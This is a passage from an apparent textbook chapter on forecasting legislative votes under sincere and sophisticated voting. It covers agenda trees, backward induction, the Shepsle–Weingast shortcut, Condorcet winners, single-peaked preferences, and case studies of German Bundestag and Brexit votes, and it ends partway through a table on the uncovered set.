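Miller (2009), in *Agenda trees and sincere voting*, replied that such trees don't adequately represent some common parliamentary agendas, so Schwartz's definition can't always be applied. In *Agendas and sincerity*, Miller added that when a vote isn't between two options, there may be no evident principle for choosing which option each side of the vote should represent. Farquharson's trees don't require this choice, and they allow more than one definition of sincere voting.

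Under the successive procedure, the predicted result can depend heavily on what a no vote is taken to stand for. Suppose that in the four-option example the order is x, w, z, y and y is the status quo. A yes to x adopts x. If a no stands for the next option, voters 1 and 2 reject x in favour of w, voters 1 and 3 reject w in favour of z, and voters 2 and 3 reject z, which leaves y. Farquharson's definition also leads to y. If a no stands for the status quo, x is adopted unanimously on the first vote, because all three voters prefer it to y.

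Schwartz replied to Miller in 2010, arguing that the assumptions behind Farquharson's definition justify too little and rule out too much, including members who vote sincerely on principle and agendas that aren't fixed in advance. The second exclusion matters in practice for amendments like g and h. Miller notes that under standard procedure, members vote on the first amendment before anyone formally proposes the second, although they usually know it is coming. If they don't know, they can't compare all four versions, so it is more realistic to assume that they judge g against the current text. If the full list is public and members care mainly about which version becomes law, Farquharson's definition is at least as plausible. We can't tell from the argument over trees which case describes a particular legislature.

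The dispute matters little under the standard amendment procedure. Each vote eliminates one of two options and leaves all the others available. Members compare those two options under Farquharson's definition, and the two sides of the vote would represent the same two options in an Ordeshook–Schwartz tree. Both definitions therefore produce the same votes, and the forecaster can trace the winners through the table.

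However, legislatures using this procedure often allow compatible amendments too. Before choosing a definition, the forecaster should check whether members' views of one amendment depend on what happens to the other, as they do in the example, where member 1 wants g only if h fails and member 2 wants g only if h passes. If no member's view of either amendment depended on the other, the two definitions would give the same result. Each amendment would pass if a majority favoured it, and the final vote would be between the resulting bill and the status quo. If members' views do depend on the other amendment, the forecaster should work out the result under both definitions and say which one the sincere prediction uses.

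## Predicting the result of sophisticated voting

To predict the result of sophisticated voting, the forecaster has to work backward from the last vote, rather than forward from the first as with sincere voting. Members who look ahead can't tell what is at stake in the first vote until they know what each result would lead to. The forecaster starts with the last vote because nothing follows it.

### Solving the tree from the end

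The forecaster uses *backward induction*, first replacing each last vote in the tree with the option that would win it. This leaves a shorter tree with new last votes, and the forecaster repeats this step until only the first vote remains. The option that replaces a voting point is that point's *sophisticated equivalent*, the final result if the committee gets there and all later votes are sophisticated.

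In the four-option example, voter 1 ranks the options z, w, x, y; voter 2 ranks them w, x, y, z; and voter 3 ranks them x, y, z, w. The voting order is x, w, z, y. Working upwards from the last votes gives the following results.

| Vote | On the ballot | Where the two sides lead | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, if x is left | x against y | x or y | x, 3–0 |
| Third, if w is left | w against y | w or y | w, 2–1 |
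| Third, if z is left | z against y | z or y | y, 2–1 |
| Second, if x won the first | x against z | x or y | x, 3–0 |
| Second, if w won the first | w against z | w or y | w, 2–1 |
| First | x against w | x or w | w, 2–1 |

The fifth row matters most. If w wins the first vote, it faces z in the second. If w wins again, it would beat y in the final vote, but if z wins, it would lose to y. The second vote is therefore in effect a choice between w and y, and voters 1 and 2 prefer w.

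The committee adopts w, whereas sincere voting in the same order gives y. The outcomes differ because of one ballot, voter 1's at the second vote. Voter 1 likes z best and would sincerely support it against w, but z would then lose to y, which voter 1 likes least. By voting for w, voter 1 gets a second choice instead of a fourth. Voter 3 gets a last choice instead of a second and cannot prevent this, because voters 1 and 2 outvote voter 3 every time.

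Osborne proves that we can treat the committee as one imaginary person who prefers one option to another whenever a majority does. This person's preferences may run in a cycle, so they might have no favorite among the four options, but they can still decide each vote because they never choose between more than two results at once. The forecaster therefore needs only the table of pairwise majorities.

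### Why looking ahead is not enough

To predict the result, it is not enough to assume that members look ahead and do the best they can, given how the others vote. That assumption describes a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no voter could get a better result by changing only their own strategy, and this condition rules out almost nothing in voting.

As in the 99-member assembly, no single member can overturn a unanimous vote. If all three voters plan to support y at the third vote, whatever it faces, y is certain to win, even against x, which all three prefer. Osborne shows that with three or more voters, any option can win this way in any tree of two-way majority votes, even if the plans have to be in equilibrium at every point in the tree.

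Farquharson's remedy was to remove weakly dominated strategies repeatedly, and the repetition is essential. At the start, voter 1's plan to support z against w at the second vote is not weakly dominated, because the other voters might later choose z over y. After we remove every strategy that supports a less-liked option at a last vote, voters 2 and 3 are sure to choose y over z. Supporting z can then lead only to y, so the plan becomes weakly dominated.

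Doing this by hand takes patience. The tree has seven voting points, counting the vote between z and y twice, so each voter has 2⁷, or 128, strategies, even if they respond only to which option won each earlier vote and not to the tally. Three voters can combine these in about two million ways. Removing mistakes at the four last votes leaves each voter with eight strategies. Removing them next at the two second votes leaves two, and then removing them at the first vote leaves one, which gives the solution in the table.

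McKelvey and Niemi (1978), in *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures*, replaced this comparison of complete strategies with a series of small problems. Members work out the winner of every possible last vote, so they know which results they are choosing between at the vote before, and they continue this way back to the first vote. Each vote is then a choice between two known results, and supporting the one they prefer can never hurt them. The table shows this calculation.

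Repeatedly removing dominated strategies also settles the result under many other common voting rules. *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes* (Moulin, 1979) calls such rules "dominance solvable" and shows that they include voting by veto and voting by a series of two-way choices.

Removing dominated strategies predicts the winner more reliably than it predicts individual votes. Hummel (2005), in *Iterative Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Binary Voting Agendas*, describes three voters who announce their votes in turn and all prefer the same one of two options. If we first remove only some of the second and third voters' dominated strategies, we can leave them with strategies under which the worse option can win only if the first voter votes for the better one. The first voter then does best to vote for the worse option, and the other two elect the better one anyway. If we remove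 strategies in a different order, all three vote for the option they prefer.

The winner is the same either way because every voter ranks the options strictly. Such a voter can be indifferent between two results only if both adopt the same option, and then all the other voters are indifferent too. This argument fails if some voters rank two options equally. Hummel shows that with more than two options, there may then be no order of removal that leaves only the results of backward induction.

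### What members have to know, and what they may not do

Members need to know the voting order before they start. Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990) note in *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight* that members don't need to know each other's individual preferences, only which option in each pair a majority prefers. Voter 1 can work out that z would lose to y without knowing who would vote against z. Members must also expect their colleagues to reason in the same way. If voter 1 expected voter 2 to support z against y by mistake, it would make sense for voter 1 to vote for z at the second vote.

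The calculation assumes that no pair is tied. It still works if a tie-breaking rule always favours the same option in a pair, since that option then counts as beating the other. If the winner of a tie depends on which option was the motion, the forecaster can still solve the tree by working backwards from the final vote, but can no longer merge voting points or rely on a single pairwise table.

The most demanding assumption is that members can't make binding deals. If they could, voters 1 and 3, who both prefer z to w, could agree before the meeting to support z throughout, sparing voter 3 a last choice. Voter 2 could then offer voter 3 a deal on x, which both prefer to z, and voter 1 could offer voter 2 a deal on w, which both prefer to x, returning the committee to w.

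According to Miller and colleagues, bargaining of this kind stops when it reaches a Condorcet winner, which no majority wants to abandon. If there isn't one, it stops more or less arbitrarily, for instance when time runs out. The voting order no longer matters, because any majority that has agreed on an option can vote as a bloc until that option wins. A forecaster who expects firm deals should therefore study the negotiations, since solving the tree will help little.

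### A shortcut without the tree

In the conference paper *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, Shepsle and Weingast (1981) studied what majority rule produces when all members act strategically. Their 1984 article on the subject contains a shortcut for the amendment procedure that gives the same result as backward induction without drawing a tree.

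The forecaster lists the options in voting order, x₁ to xₖ, and gives each position an entry, working backwards from the last. The entry for xₖ is xₖ itself. Each earlier option becomes the entry for its own position if it beats every entry already written. Otherwise, the forecaster repeats the most recent entry. The entry for the first position is the option that sophisticated members adopt.

With the order x, w, z, y, this takes three steps.

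| Position | Option | Comparison with the entries so far | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | y | none | y |
| 3 | z | loses to y | y |
| 2 | w | beats y | w |
| 1 | x | loses to w | w |

The first position holds w, which matches the result from the tree. This method saves more work, compared with drawing the full tree, as the number of options grows. *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (Banks, 1985) gives an example with five options, where the full tree has 15 voting points. Banks numbers the options from the last vote backwards. In the numbering used here, the majorities are as follows.

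| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂, x₃, x₅ | x₄ |
| x₂ | x₃, x₄ | x₁, x₅ |
| x₃ | x₄, x₅ | x₁, x₂ |
| x₄ | x₁, x₅ | x₂, x₃ |
| x₅ | x₂ | x₁, x₃, x₄ |

Option x₅ fills the last position. Option x₄ fills the fourth because it beats x₅, and x₃ fills the third because it beats both. Option x₂ beats x₃ and x₄ but loses to x₅, so x₃ is repeated in the second position. Option x₁ beats x₃ and x₅ but loses to x₄, so x₃ is repeated in the first position and wins. Both x₁ and x₂ beat x₃, and x₁ wins more pairwise contests than any other option, but each would lose to an option that enters later.

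### Why the shortcut works

Osborne's full proof starts with short voting orders and builds up to longer ones. With two options there is a single vote, and the shortcut gives the correct winner. Now suppose the shortcut is right for every order with fewer than k options, and take an order with k options.

The first vote is between x₁ and x₂, and the winner then faces x₃, x₄ and the rest. The entries from the third position on are the same whichever wins, because the forecaster writes them before considering either x₁ or x₂. Let e be the entry in the third position. After the first vote only k − 1 options remain, so the shortcut gives the right answer from there. If x₁ wins the first vote, the committee ends up with x₁ when x₁ beats all the entries from the third position on, and with e otherwise. The same goes for x₂, so there are four cases.

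| Does x₁ beat all the later entries? | Does x₂? | What the first vote decides between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | x₁ and x₂ | whichever beats the other |
| yes | no | x₁ and e | x₁ |
| no | yes | e and x₂ | x₂ |
| no | no | e and e | e |

In the second and third rows, the option that beats all the later entries must beat e, since e is one of them. The shortcut gives the same four results. If x₂ beats all the later entries, it gets the second position, and x₁ must beat x₂ as well as those entries to get the first. If x₂ fails, the second position holds e, and x₁ gets the first position if it beats all the later entries. Whenever x₁ fails, the first position repeats the second. The shortcut is therefore right for k options too, and so for any number.

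The example falls under the first row. Both x and w beat y, the only later entry, so the first vote really is between x and w.

### Which comparisons matter

The shortcut also shows which pairwise results the prediction depends on. In the order x, w, z, y, they are y against z, w against y and x against w. If the forecaster has any one of these wrong, the prediction changes from w to x, but a mistake about any of the other three pairs does not change it.

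The sincere prediction depends on a different set of pairwise results. It needs the result of w against z, which doesn't affect what sophisticated members adopt, even though they vote on that pair. It doesn't need w against y. Sincere members vote between z and y, but sophisticated members eliminate z before that vote, so to predict what they adopt, the forecaster needs to know how z would do against y in a vote that won't take place.

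Shepsle and Weingast call an option *innocuous* if it never gets its own position in the sequence. Here x and z are innocuous, and removing either from the agenda would leave w the winner. Option y loses but is not innocuous. Without it, the order would be x, w, z. Option z would hold the last position, w would lose to z, and x would beat z and win. All three voters prefer x to y, yet including y on the agenda keeps x from winning. With y on the agenda, z never gets its own position, and z is the only option that beats w.

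### Other procedures

The successive procedure has a simpler shortcut. An option gets its own position if it beats the entry just after it, even if it loses to others. This is because a yes vote adopts the option immediately, so members compare it only with what they would get by rejecting it.

When the 99-member assembly uses the order a, b, q, the amended bill, a, beats b but loses to q, so it fails the amendment test and passes the successive one. The shortcuts therefore give the same winners as the trees, b under the amendment procedure and a under the successive one.

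On other trees, the forecaster has to solve the votes one by one, and the results can be odd. Osborne shows that under both standard procedures, a winning option still wins if a member moves it up in their ranking. This can fail if the committee first votes on the order in which to consider the options. In one of Osborne's exercises, relabeled here, three members rank four options as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
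|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | p | s | t |
| 2 | s | t | r | p |
| 3 | t | p | s | r |

The committee uses the successive procedure but first chooses between the order p, r, s, t and its reverse. The first order leads to p and the reverse leads to s. Members 1 and 3 prefer p to s, so the committee chooses the first order and adopts p. Now suppose member 1 comes to prefer p to r. The first order still leads to p, but the reverse now leads to t, which members 2 and 3 prefer to p. The committee therefore switches to the reverse order and adopts t, member 1's last choice, so p loses because it gained support.

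### Why it helps to enter early

In the amendment procedure, the last option, xₖ, can win under sophisticated voting only if it is a Condorcet winner. If xₖ holds the first position, it must hold every position, because it could not have returned once another option had entered the sequence. Every other option was therefore tested against xₖ alone and failed, so xₖ beats them all.

In the standard procedure, the status quo is the last option, so sophisticated members reject a bill altogether only if the status quo beats every version of it on the agenda. Under sincere voting, the status quo is much more likely to win from that position, since it wins whenever there are three options and they form a cycle.

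Moving an option earlier also never turns it from a winner into a loser, provided the others keep their relative order. Suppose v wins and we swap it with u, the option just before it. The entries for the later positions stay the same, and v beats all of them, since otherwise it could not have won. The only new option v might have to beat is u, which now comes after it.

If u loses to one of those later entries, it doesn't get its own position, so v doesn't need to beat it. If u beats them all, then only v can have kept it from getting its own position in the original order, so v beats u too. Either way, v passes the test. Every option that enters before these two still loses to v or to a later entry, as it did originally, so v still gets the first position. Repeating the swap moves v as far forward as we like.

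Moving an option earlier in the order can also make it win. In the example, swapping the last two options in the order w, y, z, x has opposite effects on x under sincere and sophisticated voting.

| Order | Sincere result | Sophisticated result |
|---|---|---|
| w, y, z, x | x | w |
| w, y, x, z | z | x |

Under sincere voting, x wins when it enters last, because it meets only z, the survivor of the earlier votes. If it enters one place earlier, it has to face w and loses. Under sophisticated voting, x can't win from the last place because w beats it, but it can win from one place earlier because z is then last. Option x beats z, but w doesn't beat z and so fails the test.

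This reverses well-known advice. Duncan Black suggested that a motion's chances improve the later it enters the voting. *A precise restatement and extension of Black's theorem on voting orders* (Niemi and Gretlein, 1985) proves a formal version and concludes that someone who doesn't know the majority's preferences should order the options from their least to their most preferred. If the members are sophisticated, last is the worst place for a favourite. Entering early doesn't guarantee a win either, since x enters first in the order x, w, z, y and still loses.

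### Foresight and memory

Miller and colleagues also interpret the shortcut as the procedure of a small committee that considers proposals one at a time and always has a provisional decision. The committee adopts a new proposal only if a majority prefers it to the current decision and to every earlier decision it has since replaced. Members follow their real preferences without looking ahead, but they remember what the committee has already adopted.

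Suppose the proposals come up in the order x, w, z, y. The committee starts with x and replaces it with w. A majority prefers z to w, but the committee turns z down because a majority also prefers x to z, and it has already replaced x with something better. It turns y down because both x and w beat it, and ends with w. Under ordinary sincere voting in the amendment procedure, the committee compares each new proposal only with the current winner, so it goes from w to z and then to y.

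The rule for this process is the Shepsle–Weingast shortcut with the order reversed. If the order x, w, z, y is reversed to y, z, w, x, a committee with memory would start with y, turn down z because y beats it, adopt w, and turn down x because w beats it. These are the same steps as in the earlier table. Sophisticated members avoid an option that would lose to something still to come, while a committee with memory avoids one that would lose to something it has already had. Anything true of one process is therefore true of the other in the opposite order, so entering late never hurts under the process with memory.

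The comparison is mathematically exact but describes committees less precisely. Miller and colleagues say how the committee as a whole decides, but not how individual members would have to vote to produce those decisions. If each member supported a proposal only when they preferred it to every earlier decision, the committee could reach different results, because different majorities may prefer the proposal to different decisions while too few members prefer it to all of them.

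They suggest instead that opponents of a new proposal could persuade their colleagues by pointing out that it is worse than something the committee has already improved on. Thomas Schwartz told them that this argument should apply equally to proposals the committee had considered and rejected straight away. They accept that it sometimes might, but think past decisions are a more natural standard of comparison, especially if the committee put them into effect for a while.

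## Checking whether the two predictions differ

If the sincere and sophisticated models predict the same winner, the forecaster usually doesn't need to decide which one describes the members. Sometimes the forecaster can see from the pairwise majorities that the predictions will match before working out either one.

### When one option beats all the others

Suppose c is a Condorcet winner. Sincere members adopt it under any amendment order, because c wins the vote in which it enters and every vote after that.

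Sophisticated members also adopt c, as the shortcut shows. Option c beats every later entry, so the forecaster enters it at its own position. Every earlier option loses to c, so the forecaster repeats c at each position back to the first. Osborne's proof for other trees of two-way majority votes is similar. Option c wins any last vote where it is available. At the vote before, one side therefore leads to c, which beats whatever the other side leads to, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier vote.

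The forecaster can use this result without knowing the voting order or the full table of pairs. Eight options form 28 pairs, but the seven that include c are enough to show that c beats every other option.

### Three options

With three options and no ties, there are three pairwise contests, each with one winner. Either one option wins both of its contests and is the Condorcet winner, or each option wins one and the three form a cycle.

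When three options form a cycle, sincere members adopt the last option to enter, but sophisticated members don't, because that option isn't a Condorcet winner. So with three options, the two predictions differ exactly when there is a cycle.

Sophisticated members instead adopt whichever of the first two options beats the last one. In a three-option cycle, this is always the option that would lose a sincere first vote, since the winner of that vote then loses to the last option. In the 99-member assembly, b would lose a sincere first vote to a, but sophisticated members adopt b because it beats q and a doesn't. Sincere voting in such a cycle always ends with the last option, so a majority always prefers the sophisticated result. Here, 75 of the 99 members prefer b to q.

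### Four options or more

With four options, the two predictions can agree even when there is a cycle. In the four-option example, sincere members adopt w when the agenda order is y, z, w, x. In the shortcut, x fills the last position, and w fills the third because it beats x. Neither earlier option replaces w, since z beats w but loses to x, and y loses to w. Sophisticated members therefore also adopt w.

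Only z could have defeated w, but it enters too early. Sincere members eliminate z before w enters. Sophisticated members know that if z survived, it would lose to x in the final vote.

In the example, the two predictions match in only four of the 24 possible orders, those in which w enters third and either x or y enters last.

If the top cycle set has one member, that option wins under both models. If it has three, the predictions always differ, because options outside the set affect neither result and the three-option rule applies to those inside. If it has four or more, the forecaster has to calculate both results.

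### How often cycles occur

Simulations with hypothetical voters have often suggested that cycles are common. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (van Deemen, 2014) surveyed the observed cases and concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. Larger datasets have since made it fairly clear that cycles are rare in elections.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the ratings were turned into rankings. In the 212 parliamentary elections, they found no cycle that left the country without a Condorcet winner. They found one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, and it disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Four elections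 had a cycle among parties below the Condorcet winner, which would not affect either prediction.

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in ranked ballots.

| Ballots | Contests | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 |

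Fewer than one in a hundred contests in the three sets of elections lacked a Condorcet winner, compared with about one in four of the online polls. The polls are closer to committees in size, since those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options.

But a poll can also lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie, which is more likely when there are few voters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) distinguishes the two situations in a varied collection of rankings, including rankings of cities and Tour de France riders. In 86% of cases, one option beat all the others. In another 8%, an option was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. These ties account for more than half of the cases without a Condorcet winner, and a committee with a tie-breaking rule may have no cycle in such a case.

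Real cycles can also depend on very few voters. In the 2021 election for a Minneapolis council seat, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. About 10,000 people voted, and if eight of those who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. A forecaster who estimates preferences from speeches or party positions will rarely be that accurate, so when a pair is close, it makes sense to work out both predictions under each possible result for that pair.

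These figures probably understate how often cycles occur in legislatures. Candidates don't usually run in order to create a cycle, but a legislator can draft a killer amendment to create one. The low frequency of cycles is a reason to expect a Condorcet winner, but the forecaster should still check the pairwise majorities.

### Single-peaked preferences

Cycles may be rare because people often judge the options on a common scale. Preferences are *single-peaked* if we can arrange the options in one order, the same for everybody, so that each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Members choosing a level of spending often have preferences like this. One may want a high level and another a low one, but nobody prefers both extremes to the middle.

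Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such a group always has a Condorcet winner. If the members are lined up from left to right by their favourite options, the winner is the middle member's favourite. It beats any option to its right because the middle member and everyone to that member's left prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument works against any option to its left.

With three options, preferences are single-peaked if there is an option that nobody ranks last, since that option can go in the middle. The 99-member assembly fails this test because the 40 rank a last, the 35 rank q last, and the 24 rank b last.

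Some sets of options don't fit on a line, because bills may differ in two or three ways at once, with neither of two bills clearly more extreme. Kleiner and Moldovanu therefore place the options on a *preference tree*, which links options that are close in content and has exactly one path between any two of them. (This is different from a voting tree, which shows the possible votes.) Preferences are single-peaked on a preference tree if they are single-peaked along every path.

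Gabrielle Demange proved in 1982 that these preferences, too, always produce a Condorcet winner, although the other options may form cycles. Suppose a compromise, d, is linked to three rival proposals, a, b and c, which are not linked to each other.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | b | c |
| 2 | b | d | c | a |
| 3 | c | d | a | b |

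Alternatives a, b and c form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. But d beats each of them by two votes to one, although it is nobody's first choice.

### When members don't know each other's preferences

A Condorcet winner wins if all members are sincere, or if they are all sophisticated and know the majorities. It can lose if some members look ahead and others don't, or if members are unsure about their colleagues.

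Kleiner and Moldovanu's *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting* gives an example with three members, who could be choosing between low, medium and high spending.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | medium | high |
| 2 | medium | high | low |
| 3 | high | medium | low |

Medium is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the voting order is low, medium, high. If everyone votes sincerely, medium beats low and then high. But if member 3 votes for low at the first vote while the others stay sincere, low wins and then loses to high, which is member 3's favourite. Member 1 can prevent this by voting for medium at the first vote, but that means giving up on low, which a member who doesn't know the others' preferences may not want to do. Kleiner and Moldovanu construct an equilibrium in which members are uncertain about each other's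 preferences and medium sometimes loses this way.

The problem disappears if the order is low, high, medium. Whichever extreme wins the first vote then loses to medium, so member 3 gains nothing by voting for low. In the original order, by contrast, a win for low in the first vote eliminates medium and leaves a choice between low and high.

### The theorem on coherent votes

A vote is coherent if, whichever side wins, the remaining options include every option that lies between any two of them on the line or preference tree. Kleiner and Moldovanu call a series of such votes a convex agenda. They proved in 2017 that if preferences are single-peaked on a line and the agenda is convex, sincere voting is an equilibrium and the members adopt the Condorcet winner. They later extended the theorem to trees.

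Sincere voting here follows Farquharson's definition. Members ignore any option that both sides share, then choose the side with the option they like most among the rest. The side they choose therefore always contains their favourite among the options still available.

The equilibrium doesn't depend on what members believe about one another. As long as the others vote sincerely, no member could do better by voting differently, even after learning everyone's rankings. The equilibrium also doesn't depend on whether members see the earlier tallies.

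The first of the proof's two parts shows that sincere members never eliminate the Condorcet winner, c. Suppose a majority voted for a side without c. Because that side is connected, every path from c into it enters at the same option, e. Each member of the majority has their favourite on that side, so e either is that favourite or lies between it and c. All of them would then prefer e to c, which is impossible because no majority prefers another option to c.

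The second part shows that no member gains by voting for the other side. The argument is simplest when the two sides share no options, which is the case Osborne proves. Take a member whose favourite is on the left side. Switching to the right matters only if the other members divide equally. Let e now be the option on the left that is linked to the right side. The half who vote for the right have their favourites there, so they prefer e to anything else on the left. Another option on the left can therefore beat e only if all the remaining members prefer it, including the one thinking of switching. By the first part, the left side leads to its own Condorcet winner, which must be either e or something this member prefers to e. Every path from the member's favourite to the right side passes through e, so the member prefers e to anything on the right and has no reason to switch.

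The sides of a vote in the amendment procedure do share options. The proof for that case is longer, but the conclusion about the winner is the same.

The theorem assumes that members know their own preferences and don't change them during the voting. In *Voting with Interdependent Values*, Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2022) study members whose favourite option depends partly on what the others know. In their basic model, each member has one of two opposing pieces of information. Amendment votes between the most extreme remaining options still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as the chair announces each tally. The successive procedure can fail to select that winner even if it takes extreme options first, because members learn about the views on only one side at a time.

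### What order the amendment procedure needs

Every vote in the amendment procedure is coherent only if members always vote between two options at the ends of the line or tree. With four options numbered along a line, they start with 1 against 4. If 1 wins, it faces 3, and if 4 wins, it faces 2. The next option therefore depends on the last result, which a fixed voting order doesn't allow.

Kleiner and Moldovanu prove that a fixed order gives only coherent votes if and only if the preference tree is a star with the last option at its centre. The compromise d and its three rivals form a star, so any order that ends with d gives only coherent votes. With three options on a line, the middle one has to enter last.

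In the standard procedure, the status quo is voted on last. It is often at one end of the line, with a moderate reform next to it and a radical reform at the other end. The first vote, between the two reforms, is then not coherent, because if the radical reform wins, only the two extremes remain.

In a vote on pensions in the upper house of the Swiss parliament, a radical reform beat a moderate one by 24 votes to 19, then lost to the status quo by 30 to 13. If preferences were single-peaked, anyone who preferred the radical reform to the moderate one also preferred it to the status quo, so under sincere voting it should have kept its 24 votes. Kleiner and Moldovanu conclude that some members voted for the radical reform to get rid of the moderate one, which was probably the Condorcet winner.

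The two predictions can agree even when the fixed order isn't coherent. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins under both. But unless every vote is coherent, the forecaster has to consider how much members know and whether some of them are more strategic than others.

The successive procedure is easier to make coherent, because each vote only has to be on an option at one of the ends. A parliament can meet this condition with a fixed order that puts extreme proposals first, as the German Bundestag does.

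### The Bundestag's abortion vote

After reunification, Germany needed a single abortion law to replace the different laws of East and West. In June 1992, the Bundestag voted on seven bills by the successive procedure, in the order A to G. If all of them failed, the status quo, H, would remain. The parties let their members vote freely.

Kleiner and Moldovanu worked out each member's favourite from the voting record. If members were sincere and every vote was coherent, a member's first yes vote was for their favourite. The last column gives ranges because some members abstained.

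| Option | Main provision | Yes | No | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost any abortion legal | 17 | 632 | 17–23 |
| B | Nearly the same as A | 17 | 633 | 0–4 |
| C | Legal only to save the mother's life | 104 | 492 | 102–158 |
| D | Legal for 12 weeks with counselling; women punished for later abortions | 74 | 575 | 72–77 |
| E | Legal for 12 weeks; no punishment for later abortions | 236 | 402 | 204–224 |
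| F | Legal only on medical or psychosocial grounds | 272 | 369 | 130–188 |
| G | No punishment in the first 12 weeks; counselling required, but the woman decides | 355 | 283 | 30–55 |
| H | Status quo | – | – | 1–7 |

The compromise, G, passed although at most 55 members liked it best. The most common voting record, shared by 203 members, was yes on E, no on F and yes on G. Another 71 members voted yes only on D and G.

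Kleiner and Moldovanu looked for a preference tree that made every vote coherent and fitted as many members' records as possible. Eight options can form 262,144 trees, of which 5,040 make the Bundestag's order coherent. The two they selected as the best fit matched the records of 601 and 610 of the 638 members who took part in every vote. In both trees, E, G, H and F form a line in that order, with D attached to G and C attached to F. The trees differ only in where they place A and B.

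This test is demanding because seven yes-or-no votes allow 128 records without abstentions, and only eight of them are consistent with sincere voting on a given tree. Kleiner and Moldovanu chose the trees for their fit, but a survey of more than 70 members after the vote provides some independent support, since most reported preferences that were single-peaked on the tree that fitted 601 records.

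The tree also shows why G was the Condorcet winner. H lies between G and the two restrictive bills, F and C, so anyone who preferred either bill to G also preferred H to G. Since G beat H by 355 to 283, it would have beaten F and C as well. At most 224 members liked E best and at most 77 liked D best, so neither could have beaten G even with the votes of all the supporters of A and B.

A forecaster in 1992 would have had to draw the tree from the contents of the bills, without the voting records. But one who got the tree roughly right could have predicted the winner from estimates of the members' favourites, without considering how strategically they would vote.

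The Bundestag's 2008 vote on stem cell research followed the same pattern. The four options could be ordered from a complete ban to complete freedom, and members voted on the two extremes first. Of the 546 members who voted every time without abstaining, 539 had records consistent with sincere voting.

### Why the Brexit votes fit less well

Kleiner and Moldovanu also studied eight votes that the British House of Commons held in March 2019 on leaving the European Union. The Commons combined the successive and amendment procedures and didn't put the extreme options first.

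The first four votes were on Prime Minister Theresa May's withdrawal agreement, a motion against leaving without a deal on 29 March, an amendment to rule out leaving without a deal at any time, and an alternative plan called the Malthouse proposal. If all four failed, Britain would by default leave without a deal on 29 March.

Every vote can be coherent only if leaving without a deal is at the centre of the preference tree, linked directly to the motion, the amendment and the Malthouse proposal. Members who most wanted to rule out no deal for good would then have to prefer leaving without a deal on 29 March to ruling it out for that date alone, which is hard to believe.

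May's strategy also depended on a vote that was not coherent. The Commons voted on the withdrawal agreement first, while leaving without a deal and a much softer Brexit were both still possible. May hoped each side would accept the agreement for fear of the other's preferred result, but it lost by 391 votes to 242.

Kleiner and Moldovanu then drew a more plausible tree from the content of the proposals. Sincere voting on this tree fits all but 19 of the 649 records, but the evidence is weaker than in the German case, because several rankings can produce the same record. The votes are not coherent on this tree, so the theorem does not account for members voting sincerely. Kleiner and Moldovanu suggest that members did so because they had to explain their votes to their constituents.

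In the later votes, it isn't clear which option was the Condorcet winner. The Commons voted 314 to 312 against Hilary Benn's amendment to hold indicative votes, then rejected an amendment by Jeremy Corbyn and passed May's motion to delay Brexit unamended. A sincere voter who liked Corbyn's amendment best would have voted against Benn's, even if they preferred Benn's to the unamended motion. If two of the 314 were in this position and had foreseen that Corbyn's amendment would fail, they could have passed Benn's by switching their votes.

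## Bounding the result when the voting order is not known

Forecasters often need a prediction before anyone has settled the voting order. If members are sincere, forecasters can predict only that the winner will come from the top cycle set. If members are sophisticated and use the amendment procedure, forecasters can often narrow the prediction further, because some options in the top cycle set may be unable to win under any order.

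The four-option example contains such an option. There, w beats x and y, x beats y and z, y beats z, and z beats w, so all four options are in the top cycle set. We checked all 24 possible orders and found that sophisticated members adopt w in 12, x in six, z in six and y in none. Option y is ruled out because x beats it and also beats z, the only option that y beats.

### Covering

Option x *covers* y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. The *uncovered set* contains the options that no other option covers. Nicholas Miller introduced both ideas in 1980, and *In Search of the Uncovered Set* (Miller 2007) reviews what theorists have learned about them since. If x covers y and y covers z, then x covers z, so covering can't form a cycle, and a finite list always has at least one uncovered option. A Condorcet winner covers everything else, so it is the only uncovered option. If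 there is no Condorcet winner, at least three options are uncovered.

If every member prefers x to y, then x covers y, because anyone who prefers y to a third option also prefers x to it. But x can also cover y without unanimity, and in the 99-member assembly 50 votes in each comparison would be enough.

An uncovered option beats every other option either directly or through one intermediary. To see why, suppose x is uncovered and doesn't beat y. There are no ties, so y beats x. But y doesn't cover x, so x must beat some option z that y doesn't beat. Then x beats z and z beats y. The converse also holds. If x beats y, or beats some z that beats y, then y can't cover x. An option that reaches every other in one or two steps is therefore uncovered. (The top cycle set allows chains of any length.)

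### Finding the uncovered set

Banks turns this two-step rule into a calculation and applies it to five options. The majorities are the same as in the earlier five-option example, with x₃ and x₄ swapped. The subscripts now only label the options, since the voting order is unknown.

| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂, x₄, x₅ | x₃ |
| x₂ | x₃, x₄ | x₁, x₅ |
| x₃ | x₁, x₅ | x₂, x₄ |
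| x₄ | x₃, x₅ | x₁, x₂ |
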